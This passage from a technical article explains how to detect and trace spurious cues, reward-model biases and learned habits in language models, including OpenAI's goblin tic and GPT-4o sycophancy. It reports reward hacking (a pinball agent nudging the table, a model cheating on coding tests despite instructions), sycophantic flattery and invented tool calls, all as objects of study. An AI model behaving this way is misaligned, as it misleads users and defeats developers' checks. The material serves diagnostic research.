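Full removal can also make a reward model worse. In another test, each answer ended with a statement of low, medium or high confidence, and the researchers measured how well the statement a reward model favoured correlated with its actual accuracy. Removing the confidence direction raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork-Qwen-8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork-Llama-8B. At half strength (α = 0.5), the correlation in Skywork-Llama-8B stayed at 0.35.

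The method did not work well for sycophancy. On a test of general knowledge, removing the agreement direction from the AllenAI model reduced its agreement with wrong suggestions from 50.0% to 36.2%. But among questions the model had misjudged, the share it got right after a correct suggestion also fell, from 82.6% to 37.2%. Agreeing with the user is often correct, and the reward model seems to represent useful and harmful agreement in much the same way.

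Fein and colleagues also put style in this resistant group, though their evidence for this is weaker. They trained a linear classifier to detect each bias from the hidden state, removed the direction it used and retrained it. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, detection of length in the AllenAI model fell from 0.996 to 0.509, as expected if a single direction carried the bias. But detection of style also fell, to between 0.53 and 0.62, about as low as for the biases that the method could reduce.

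The corrections did little damage elsewhere. Average accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% at worst, although the statistical test only ruled out losses of more than 5 points. The benchmark is also an imperfect measure, because the UNMASK search found surface patterns in it that correlate with the chosen answers.

The length correction helped only slightly when each reward model picked the best of 64 answers to new maths problems, raising average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. DeBERTa accounts for all of that gain, and no other model's accuracy changed by more than 0.2 points. Fein and colleagues did not train a language model with the corrected rewards, so the effect on training is unknown.

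They compared their method with an older length correction, which cut the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled answers to all prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the correlation was 0.116 with the older method and about 0.10 with no correction. The correlation within each prompt is the one that matters for a developer who uses GRPO.

### Searching for biases without a list

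Fein and colleagues chose in advance which biases to test. RewardExplainer instead trains a language model, the explainer, to suggest what a given reward model might be responding to, and tests each suggestion with rewrites. He and colleagues built it in three stages:

1. **Imitation.** GPT-4o looked at 4,825 pairs of answers that the reward model had scored and proposed reasons for the higher score, such as "uses bullet points". The explainer learned to imitate these proposals.
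2. **Testing.** The explainer proposed reasons for 4,000 further pairs. Another language model added the feature to the lower-scoring answer and removed it from the higher-scoring one. A proposal passed only if the first edit raised the score and the second lowered it.
3. **Preference training.** The explainer then learned to favour proposals that passed over those that failed, through Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

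Testing in both directions gives some protection against cases like the flying cattle, where one edit also improved the answer. But any score change in the right direction counts as a pass, however small. If edits moved scores up or down at random, about 25% of proposals would pass both tests. For a reward model called FsfairX, the feedback in the third stage raised the share of one trained explainer's proposals that passed both tests from 32.3% to 48.4%, so more than half still failed at least one. The share for GPT-4o was 35.6%.

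A reason that passes may be perfectly good, such as answering the question that the user asked. To find biases, He and colleagues looked for cases where the reward model disagreed with human annotators, and kept the reasons that passed both tests. From a sample of 50 pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, they arrived at six suspected biases:

- padding that repeats the same content
- formal or prestigious wording
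- repeating the user's own details back to them
- mentioning related topics that the user did not ask about
- assertive wording
- precise statements of uncertainty

Their examples rewrite the sentence "You can expect around 70% accuracy." The formal version, "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%", changes almost nothing except the formality. The version with precise uncertainty adds a claim of 80–90% confidence that has no basis in the prompt. That edit makes the answer less accurate as well as more precise, so it doesn't test the effect of precision alone.

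The researchers then used the biases they had found to retrain three reward models. They took pairs from an existing preference dataset and added one of the biases to the rejected answer, leaving the preferred answer unchanged. They used GPT-4o to check that the preferred answer was still better and that only the rejected one showed the bias. This left between 528 and 811 pairs per reward model, which they mixed with the same number of ordinary pairs. As a control, they trained each reward model on the same total number of pairs, all of them ordinary.

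| Reward model | Test | Before | Ordinary pairs only | With targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| FsfairX | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-1.7B | RewardHackBench | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-1.7B | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

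RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench both measure resistance to superficial features. On RewardHackBench, ordinary pairs alone produced 60–70% of the improvement. The targeted pairs added only the rest, which was about 3 points for FsfairX, 2.5 for RM-Mistral and less than half a point for Skywork. The targeted pairs made a larger difference on JudgeBiasBench, except for Skywork. Scores on a test of general judgement rose or fell by less than 2 points.

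### When better answers carry the bias

A reward model can also pick up a bias from the language model it is meant to train, because developers often collect preferences between that model's own answers. If the model's good answers share an irrelevant feature, they win comparisons because they are better, and the reward model can learn to favour the feature too. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) created this situation on purpose. The mechanism doesn't require the language model to know that it is in training, although the name suggests intent.

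They trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B on two kinds of answers to prompts that contained the words "can you". One kind was helpful and safe, and kept mentioning "AI". The other was unhelpful or harmful, and didn't. The experiment then followed the usual steps:

1. The model wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts.
2. GPT-4.1 ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. The best and worst formed a preference pair.
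3. A reward model learned from these pairs.
4. The researchers trained the language model with PPO to maximise the reward. Separately, they trained it on the pairs with DPO.

In matched pairs with similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the answer without the keyword "AI" 79.4% of the time. Yet "AI" appeared only in the chosen answer in 41.21% of the preference pairs, and only in the rejected answer in 0.12%. Twenty human annotators produced a similar imbalance, 36.05% to 1.31%.

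Hahm and colleagues then tested the reward model on 1,000 new matched pairs. The answer with "AI" scored higher in 76.9% of pairs, and the mean score was 5.84 with the keyword and 5.23 without it. If the reward model could have used only the keyword, the Bradley-Terry formula would have given it a bonus of ln(41.21 / 0.12), or nearly 6 points. The actual difference of 0.61 suggests that the reward model relied mainly on quality and gave the keyword a small bonus.

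Training with either PPO or DPO raised the share of answers that mentioned "AI" from 19.4% to 100%. Choosing the best of 16 answers by reward, with no further training, raised it from 20% to 60%. The same selection amplified all nine of the other biases that the researchers tested, including promotion of Nike and claims that one sex is superior.

The gap in quality between the two kinds of answers was extreme, so the weaker versions of the experiment are better evidence about ordinary training. When the answers with "AI" were only slightly better, selecting from 16 answers still tripled their share, from 11.0% to 33.2%. When quality was about equal, the share did not rise. The researchers also mixed biased pairs into an ordinary preference dataset, and making up 5% of the data was enough for these pairs to cause amplification comparable to the original experiment. They acknowledge that it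 is still an open question whether such a link between quality and bias arises naturally in standard training.

Biased preference data can also affect a model without the built-in link. Hahm and colleagues trained two ordinary language models with reward models based on the biased pairs. The share of answers mentioning "AI" rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other, far less than in the model with the link.

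Three methods for making reward models more robust did not solve the problem. InfoRM restricts how much information about an answer can reach the score, WARM averages the parameters of several reward models, and RRM uses altered training data to separate relevant qualities from artefacts. The table shows the results of PPO training. The last column gives the trained model's win rate against the original model, as judged by GPT-4.1.

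| Reward model | Highest share of answers with "AI" | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| WARM | 100% | above 90% |
| RRM | 67% | 70% |
| InfoRM | 59% | 64% |

The two methods that limited the bias also limited the improvement in quality. Repeating the whole process with fresh preference data had a similar effect. By the fifth round the bias was growing much more slowly, but quality was also improving much more slowly. One likely reason is that the original data contained almost no pairs in which a good answer without "AI" beat a bad answer with it. Averaging several reward models can't make up for those missing pairs, because the models all learned from the same data.

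Using reward models without the bias did not solve the problem either. Hahm and colleagues tried four reward models from other developers, all of which favoured the answer without "AI" in matched pairs. When these models were used to pick the best of several answers from the specially trained model, the share that mentioned "AI" still rose, because the answers that mentioned it were better. So a developer whose grader passes the matched-pair test should also compare the highest- and lowest-scoring rollouts for the same prompt and count how often the feature appears in each.

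## Tracing an unexpected habit back to its source

Some incidental habits get past every check on the tasks and graders. The developer first hears about them from users and must then trace them back to whatever reinforced them. OpenAI searched in this way for the source of its models' habit of mentioning goblins. Its April 2026 account shows both how to run such a search and where the evidence is weak. Outsiders can't check its main findings because only OpenAI has the rewards and the training data.

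### Counting the word

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began to investigate the model's verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen it use "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the company to check both words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The company didn't find this especially alarming at the time.

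Comparing counts across versions can show that something changed without identifying what changed. A rise of 175% could be an increase from 4 mentions per million answers to 11, and OpenAI doesn't give the underlying rates. Longer answers also give any word more chances to appear. If a model uses "goblin" equally often per thousand words but its answers double in length, the share of answers containing the word nearly doubles.

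Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, recommend reporting both the share of answers that contain an expression and the share in which a reader judges it unnecessary. If 30 of 1,000 answers mention frogs, and 27 of those are about actual frogs, the first figure is 3% and the second is 0.3%. When OpenAI looked for tics related to "goblin", it found that mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

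Wu and colleagues also advise finding suspicious words in one sample and counting them in another, because a word may stand out in the first sample partly by luck. The date of each count also matters, because a company can replace a model without changing its name, as the Chinese company Xiaomi did in September 2026, three days after the model's launch.

A quick test can easily miss an unexpected habit. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, an online post, describes about an hour spent trying to get GPT models to mention goblins. GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" ten times out of ten when asked for a creature beginning with G, and mentioned no goblins in ten conversations about fantasy and adventure. The post treats these results as evidence against the theory that training had caused the habit.

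But the habit was to use goblins as metaphors, which is different from naming one on request. Ten conversations are also too few, because a model that mentioned goblins in a quarter of such conversations would still mention none in ten about 6% of the time. The same post quotes Arena, a site that compares models, which confirmed the trend from its own traffic. That supports OpenAI's claim that the words became more common, but not its explanation.

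### Splitting by condition

The rise was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI broke down the traffic by personality. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, which added a system prompt (instructions the model receives before the conversation). The prompt for the "Nerdy" personality described a playful mentor who should "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions.

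On average, a Nerdy response mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did, from (66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5). OpenAI argued that a general internet fashion would have spread more evenly.

The split narrowed the search, but it doesn't prove that training was responsible. The prompt asks for playful language, and people who choose a nerdy personality may talk about fantasy games more often. A developer can separate these explanations by giving an older and a newer model the same questions, with and without the prompt. If the prompt alone were responsible, the older model would mention goblins as often as the newer one when both were given the prompt.

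She should also check whether the mix of users has changed. At the rates above, an increase in Nerdy's share of responses from 1% to 2.5% would by itself raise the overall frequency of goblin mentions by about 65%. A third of the mentions also came from responses without the Nerdy prompt, so nothing in that prompt can directly explain them.

### Comparing answers to the same task

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare how the rewards had scored training rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" and rollouts for the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out immediately. It favoured the rollouts with those words in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

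The comparison has to stay within a task because some tasks, such as writing a funny story, may attract both goblins and high scores. It also has to treat each reward separately, because a total can hide which one is responsible. These invented figures show the average scores for rollouts on one task:

| Reward | With "goblin" | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.70 | 0.71 | −0.01 |
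| Clarity | 0.62 | 0.65 | −0.03 |
| Playful style | 0.80 | 0.72 | +0.08 |
| Total | 2.12 | 2.08 | +0.04 |

The total shows only that goblins raise the reward slightly. The separate rows show that this increase comes from the style reward, which outweighs a small penalty from the other two.

OpenAI's 76.2% is the share of datasets in which the difference was positive, but the company doesn't report the size of the difference or the number of datasets. If there were 21 datasets, for example, 16 positive results would make 76.2%, and coin flips would produce at least that many only 1.3% of the time. But if someone checked 20 unrelated rewards, at least one would do this well by luck nearly a quarter of the time. This is less of a worry here because the split by personality had already given OpenAI reason to suspect the Nerdy reward.

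The bigger gap in the evidence is that the reward may have responded to something that accompanies the word "goblin" rather than to the word itself. Jokier answers probably contain more goblins, and a reward for playfulness ought to score them higher. Scoring pairs of answers that differ only in whether they say "little goblin" or "little problem" would settle this, but OpenAI doesn't report any such test. Either way, the reward favored rollouts with goblins. The difference matters more for the remedy, because a reward that favors whimsy in general could promote another creature instead. The raccoons and pigeons suggest that the preference extended beyond one word.

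### The spread beyond the Nerdy prompt

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it doesn't directly explain why goblins appeared without it. OpenAI therefore tracked the habit during training, both with and without the prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, a rise from 2% to 6% with the prompt would correspond to a rise from about 0.02% to 0.06% without it. The company concluded that the habit had probably transferred from responses with the prompt to those without it.

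We would expect parallel trends if the updates raised the word's log-probability by the same amount in both conditions, which shared parameters could cause. But another reward, or a batch of training data with many mentions of goblins, could also have raised both rates together. A direct test, which OpenAI does not report, would train two copies of the model, one with the Nerdy reward and one without, and compare how often they mention goblins when the prompt is absent.

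Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, ran a controlled experiment on this kind of transfer. They fine-tuned two small open models on answers that always mentioned a goblin, under each of 15 system prompts, one of which was the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. They then tested each fine-tuned model under its own training prompt and under others.

In some runs, they first trained the model to mention goblins without any system prompt. The table shows how often the models mentioned goblins, averaged over three of the training prompts.

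| Goblin training | Under the training prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Without a system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| With the training prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| First without, then with | 72.8% | 68.0% |

The first row involved no training with a prompt, so its first figure is for the prompts used in the other two rows. On its own, training with a prompt barely affected behaviour under other prompts, but after the earlier training it raised the rate under those prompts from 46.4% to 68.0%.

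Zhao and colleagues propose that a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour in every context. They suggest that when a training prompt puts the model in a state similar to this default, training changes the persona itself, so the learned habit spreads widely. They measured this similarity from hidden states before fine-tuning. The further a prompt was from the default, the more the habit stayed limited to that prompt, with average correlations of 0.72 and 0.59 in the two models. Habits trained under the bland prompt "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely. One model trained with it mentioned goblins in 60.1% of answers under that prompt and 50.5% under others.

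These results make OpenAI's explanation plausible, but they also show that a habit trained under a distinctive persona can stay almost entirely within that persona. The goblins may have spread so easily because they were already part of the model's ordinary style. The experiment also differs from OpenAI's training because it used small models that learned by imitating examples full of goblins.

Habits learned through reward can spread to prompts other than the one used in training. In another of the group's experiments, a model trained with GRPO learned to cheat on coding tests. It cheated in 49.8% of answers under its training prompt and in 41.8% to 54.7% under three other prompts, including one with an instruction not to cheat.

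### Recycled answers and the return in GPT-5.5

OpenAI found a second route for the habit when it searched GPT-5.5's SFT data, which contained many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". SFT examples often come from earlier models, so a loop can form in which a reward makes the word more common, developers reuse the answers as training data, and the next model starts with a stronger habit. As with any fine-tuning on selected answers, the word can spread even if it didn't help the answers get selected.

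The search shows that the model could have learned the habit from these examples. But OpenAI says only "many", without giving a rate or comparing it with how often goblins appear in ordinary text. To measure how much SFT contributed, the developer would have to fine-tune one copy of the model on all the examples and another on a filtered set of equal size.

OpenAI made three changes:

- It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026.
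- It removed the reward that favoured goblins.
- It filtered training data that contained creature words.

Goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell after the first change, but the drop is weak evidence that the model itself changed. At the rates above, moving every Nerdy user to the ordinary prompt would cut mentions by about two thirds even if the model stayed the same.

GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause. It mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality, so the habit no longer depended on that prompt. SFT may have passed the habit on, but OpenAI doesn't say whether GPT-5.5 was also trained with the Nerdy reward, which could have reinforced it directly.

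Employees noticed the goblins while testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction never to mention goblins, gremlins, pigeons and several other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) describes how users discovered the instruction after the release.

This suppresses the habit without removing it, and OpenAI published a command for users who wanted to switch the instruction off. A prompt can also fail to suppress a habit completely. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model to accept harmful requests, a system prompt telling it to refuse them cut acceptance from 100% to 26.2%. The model without that training accepted none.

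Public evidence doesn't make clear whether the deeper fixes worked. Wu and colleagues reviewed material up to 1 October 2026 and found that OpenAI's notes on the style of later models gave goals and selected examples, but no overall rate of verbal tics.

### The sycophancy of GPT-4o

A year before its goblin report, OpenAI had to trace a habit that no single word revealed. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

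OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. The company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, gave more detail. The GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It added that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that the memory feature sometimes made the problem worse.

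Reward changes that pass tests separately can fail when combined. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering answer 0.3 points lower than a candid one, and two new rewards each score it 0.2 points higher. The flattering answer's total is still 0.1 points lower if only one new reward is added, but 0.1 points higher if both are. The developer therefore has to score the same rollouts with each reward separately and with the full combination.

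OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and published weaker evidence for it than in the goblin case. It reported no comparison of rollouts within a task and no results from retraining without the new reward.

Its explanation of why the checks failed is more informative. The standard evaluations looked good. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the evaluations used to decide on a launch measured it. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like the update, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it because of the positive response from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

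The A/B test had a weakness. According to OpenAI, its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that had just become a reward. If users tend to reward agreement, a model that has learned to agree with them will pass such a test. Checking a suspected reward requires some evidence from a different source.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch. Repeating such tests lets developers follow a habit across versions even when it has no characteristic word. Wu and colleagues cite Anthropic, which ran about 4,000 automated investigations on each of two models in 2026. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, sycophancy averaged 1.77 for Claude Opus 5 and 1.60 for Opus 5.5. But these scores come from Anthropic itself, and someone first had to think of testing for sycophancy.

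### Maps of what a model responds to

Attribution maps can reveal a cue that nobody thought to test for. A map assigns each part of an input a share of the credit for the model's output. In Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, the shares add up to the model's score:

R₁ + R₂ + … + R_d = f(x)

Here x is an image with d parts, f(x) is the score for a category such as "horse", and each R is the relevance of one part. The method passes the score backwards through the network, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. If an image scores 10 for "horse", 7 points might come from a corner of the picture and only 2 from the horse.

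Similarly, the map showed that a classifier trained on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs was relying on a source tag to recognize horses. The tag, a line of text in a lower corner, appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures. A second classifier, a neural network, was also highly accurate but relied on the horse and rider. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the first classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

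They also made maps for a program that had learned to play a pinball video game for points. As training went on, the flippers almost disappeared from the maps. The researchers watched the games and found that the program was nudging the table to roll the ball back and forth over a scoring switch.

Someone who checks only a few maps can easily miss a cue. The chance that ten randomly chosen horse pictures include none with a tag is 11%. If only 2% of the pictures had one, the chance would be 82%. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) likewise argues that maps of individual predictions can't show that a model consistently avoids such cues.

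Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed a method that sorts the maps, called Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy:

1. Make a map for every image in a category.
2. Calculate how similar each map is to the others.
3. Group the maps so that those within a group are much more alike than those in different groups.
4. Look at examples from each group and decide whether the model is using a sensible feature.

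For horses, this produced four groups. One focused on the horse and rider, one on hurdles and other riding equipment, and two on the source tag in upright and wide pictures. SpRAy also exposed a fault in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they checked its maps by hand. The network partly recognised aeroplanes by the borders, mostly plain blue, that software had added to make their pictures square.

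Later work has reduced the inspection needed. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) added a score for how clearly the groups separate, which helps researchers decide which categories to examine first. *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) applied SpRAy to brain scans, after aligning the maps to a standard brain so that each position corresponded to the same part of the brain in every map.

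Relevance maps are harder to align for text, where a cue can appear anywhere, but a map can still help explain a specific decision. If a model chose to search when given a tagged sum, high relevance for "[short answer]" would be a reason to suspect that the tag controlled the choice, but not proof. This is why Lapuschkin and colleagues also tested their own tags by cutting and pasting them.

### Comparing versions from the inside

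A developer who has saved the model before and after training can also compare the two versions' internal states, which is called model diffing. The simplest method is to run the same text through both versions and subtract one set of hidden states from the other. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on a narrow subject leaves recognisable traces in these differences.

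A more elaborate tool, the crosscoder, breaks the hidden states of both models down into a common list of features. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept or tendency. The developer then looks for features that matter in only one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, describe the usual measure for feature i:

R = ‖dᵢᴬ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

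The two terms measure how strongly the feature contributes to reconstructing the hidden states of models A and B. A value near 1 means the feature belongs to A, a value near 0 means it belongs to B, and 0.5 means they share it equally.

Ordinary crosscoders tend to find shared features, because those help to reconstruct both models. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved part of the feature list for each model. In a simulation where they knew the right answer, this recovered more of the features unique to one model but usually raised more false alarms. They consider this worthwhile for a safety audit, where missing a feature is worse than making an unnecessary check.

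They then compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Without telling the tool what to look for, they found a Qwen feature linked to the views of the Chinese Communist Party and a Llama feature linked to claims of American superiority. Strengthening or weakening the Qwen feature changed how much the model censored itself on sensitive topics. An ordinary crosscoder found only a less distinct version of the Qwen feature and missed the Llama feature.

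Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that model diffing could have caught the sycophancy in GPT-4o before release, but they call this hypothetical. The models they compared came from different companies and differed in many ways, whereas an update may change one habit slightly. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) argues that existing crosscoders are not sensitive enough to find the subtle changes fine-tuning makes within a single model family. A tic like the goblins would be harder to find than a difference in political outlook.

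Once the developer knows the habit, she can use the earlier version of the model to find where it originates in the new one. Zhao and colleagues ran their goblin-trained models on a question while replacing part of the hidden states at one layer with those of the model before that training. In models that mentioned goblins mainly under their training prompt, replacing the states at the system prompt greatly reduced the mentions of goblins.

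That replacement had little effect in the model trained as a "helpful assistant", where goblins appeared nearly everywhere. In that model, goblins appeared less often when the researchers restored the states at the marker that opens the model's answer. This marker is the same in every conversation.

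## Testing whether a cue controls the model's behaviour

To find out whether a cue controls the model's behaviour, the developer has to change the cue and nothing else, much as Oskar Pfungst did with Clever Hans. An attribute table can only show that the cue predicts reward, and an attribution map can only suggest that the model responds to it.

### The counterfactual test

For the tag "[short answer]", the test runs as follows:

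1. Collect sums, since a model that searches on a sum is making a mistake. On factual questions it should search with or without the tag.
2. Make two versions of each sum that differ only in the tag.
3. Run the model on both versions, and record whether it searched and whether its answer was right.
4. Subtract the two search rates:

cue effect = P(search | sum with tag) − P(search | same sum without tag)

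The version without the tag matters because the model may often show the behaviour anyway. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. Without the sentence, three models picked that option about 22% of the time, partly because models tend to pick options listed early. The sentence raised the rate by 64 to 68 percentage points.

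Asking the model why it chose an answer cannot replace the test. In three of the four models that Eftekharizadeh questioned, the explanation gave the expert's opinion as the reason in at most 1.8% of cases.

Finding that a cue affects the trained model doesn't prove that training caused the effect. The developer also needs to measure the effect in the model before training and in a copy trained the same way on data without the cue. These figures from Yang and colleagues show why. The researchers took a line that normally opens a Python script and put it in front of factual questions that don't call for Python.

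| Model | Python calls with the line | Python calls without it | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.4% | 3.0% | +3.4 |
| Trained without the line | 7.9% | 3.8% | +4.1 |
| Trained with the line on maths questions | 8.5% | 3.3% | +5.2 |

The bottom row looks like a learned cue until one subtracts the 4.1 points in the row above, which leaves only 1.1.

Comparing the model before and after training isn't enough either, because training can make tool calls more common without any planted cue. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to reason and then use tools. When a request needed a tool but none was available, the share of answers that made up a tool rose from 34.8% to 90.2%.

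A stricter comparison keeps the cue in the training data but assigns it at random. A model that never saw the cue in training may react to it at test time only because it is unfamiliar, whereas random assignment makes the cue familiar but useless. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) used this design with models that learn to rate image quality. A cue that had predicted the ratings in training improved the model's performance as long as it kept its meaning. When the researchers reversed the cue, every model trained with a predictive cue did worse than its counterpart trained with random cues.

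### Planted cues in *Spurious Tool Use*

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 factual questions, which benefit from web search, and 500 maths problems, which benefit from running Python code. They used GRPO for 30 steps, with 64 questions per step and eight rollouts per question, so the model saw each question about twice. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

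In each run, they added one cue to all the questions of one kind and to none of the other. Three cues went on the factual questions:

- a web-index tag, "Source: [WEB_INDEX_742]"
- the tag "[REFERENCE]"
- an instruction to end with the final answer between two answer tags

Three cues associated with code were added to the maths problems: the header of a Python notebook cell, the opening line of a Python script and the tag "[CODE]".

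The researchers then added the search cues to new maths problems, which need no search. They used problems from DeepMath, the source of the training problems, and from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that the model had not trained on.

| Cue | DeepMath searches, with and without cue | Difference (points) | GSM8K searches, with and without cue | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index tag | 22.6% / 2.7% | +19.9 | 40.1% / 0.9% | +39.2 |
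| Answer instruction | 23.4% / 1.7% | +21.7 | 9.5% / 0.0% | +9.5 |
| "[REFERENCE]" | 9.5% / 1.8% | +7.7 | 21.3% / 1.2% | +20.1 |

The cues changed the search rate by at most 0.4 points before training and by at most 1.8 points in models trained without cues, so the larger effect in models trained with the cue came from that training.

The code cues had no comparable effect. On two sets of factual questions, they never raised the rate of Python calls by more than 1.4 points beyond what the model trained without cues showed.

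### How precise the difference is

Yang and colleagues don't state how many test questions they used. All their accuracies are multiples of 0.2%, which would fit 500 questions. Some of the search rates don't fit, since 2.7% of 500 is 13.5, so the researchers may have averaged those rates in some other way. Assuming 500 questions, the standard error of the DeepMath result for the web-index tag is

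SE = √(0.226 × 0.774 / 500 + 0.027 × 0.973 / 500) = 0.020

The 95% interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 19.9 ± 3.9 points. If there were only 200 questions, fewer than assumed here, the margin would be about 6 points and the interval would still exclude zero.

This calculation treats the tagged and untagged questions as two unrelated samples. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the differences question by question whenever both conditions use the same questions. Some questions are harder than others, or more likely to prompt a search, and this variation cancels when each question is compared with itself. If the model searched on b questions only with the tag and on c questions only without it, the paired standard error for n questions is

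SE = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Suppose the model searched on 113 of 500 tagged questions and on 13 of the same questions without the tag. If all 13 were among the 113, then b = 100, c = 0 and the margin is 3.5 points. If the two sets overlap only as much as chance would produce, b is about 110, c is about 10 and the margin stays at 3.9 points. Pairing helps little here because the model rarely searched without the tag.

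Pairing helps more when measuring accuracy. The model trained with the web-index tag solved 267 of 500 DeepMath problems (53.4%) with the tag and 270 (54.0%) without it. Treating these results as unrelated samples gives a margin of error of 6.2 points on the difference. If the model solved 20 problems only with the tag and 23 only without it, the paired margin would be 2.6 points.

Running each version several times also helps, because a model may search on one attempt and not on the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that in paired comparisons this variation between attempts typically adds more noise than the choice of questions. The developer should average the attempts for each question before calculating the standard error, because ten attempts at each of 50 questions are not 500 independent observations.

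The same applies to reworded versions of a question. Miller found that accounting for the relatedness of questions could triple the standard error on a popular test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by resampling each question together with all its paraphrases. It also includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model to measure how large a difference appears when nothing has changed.

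Yang and colleagues appear to have run a null test by accident. They report the original model's accuracy on DeepMath without any cue as 58.2% in one comparison and 55.0% in another. If both figures come from the same questions, sampling alone produced the 3.2-point gap.

Choosing questions by their results can bias the estimate of a cue's effect. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) samples each question ten times with a cue and ten times without, and keeps the question only if at least 60% of the cued answers agree with the cue. This is reasonable for building a set of cases on which to test explanations, but averaging the cue's effect over only the kept questions would exaggerate the effect.

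### Variation between training runs

The margin of 3.9 points shows roughly what would happen if the researchers tested the same trained model on other questions, but not what would happen if they trained it again. Yang and colleagues used one seed per run, so they did not directly measure how much the results would vary if they repeated the training.

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) showed how large the variation can be. The researchers trained BERT 100 times on MNLI, the sentence-pair dataset from the UNMASK tests, changing only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer. Accuracy on ordinary test questions stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%.

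They then used sentence pairs designed to expose a shortcut, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor". Both sentences contain the same words, but neither implies the other. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

GRPO can produce equally steady averages. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), three GRPO runs with different seeds averaged between 49.5% and 50.2% on maths tests. The BERT result is a reason not to assume that runs with such similar scores learned the same shortcuts, but it comes from supervised training, and shortcuts might vary less under GRPO.

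To include this variation, the developer has to treat each training run as one observation. Suppose five runs with the same tag give cue effects of 8, 14, 20, 28 and 35 points. Their mean is 21 and their standard deviation 10.8. With so few runs, the 95% interval is

21 ± 2.78 × 10.8 / √5 = 21 ± 13 points

Each run might have a margin of only 4 points on its own test questions. Adding questions would shrink that margin but barely change the 13. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a study of reward hacking, used four or five training runs per condition for this reason.

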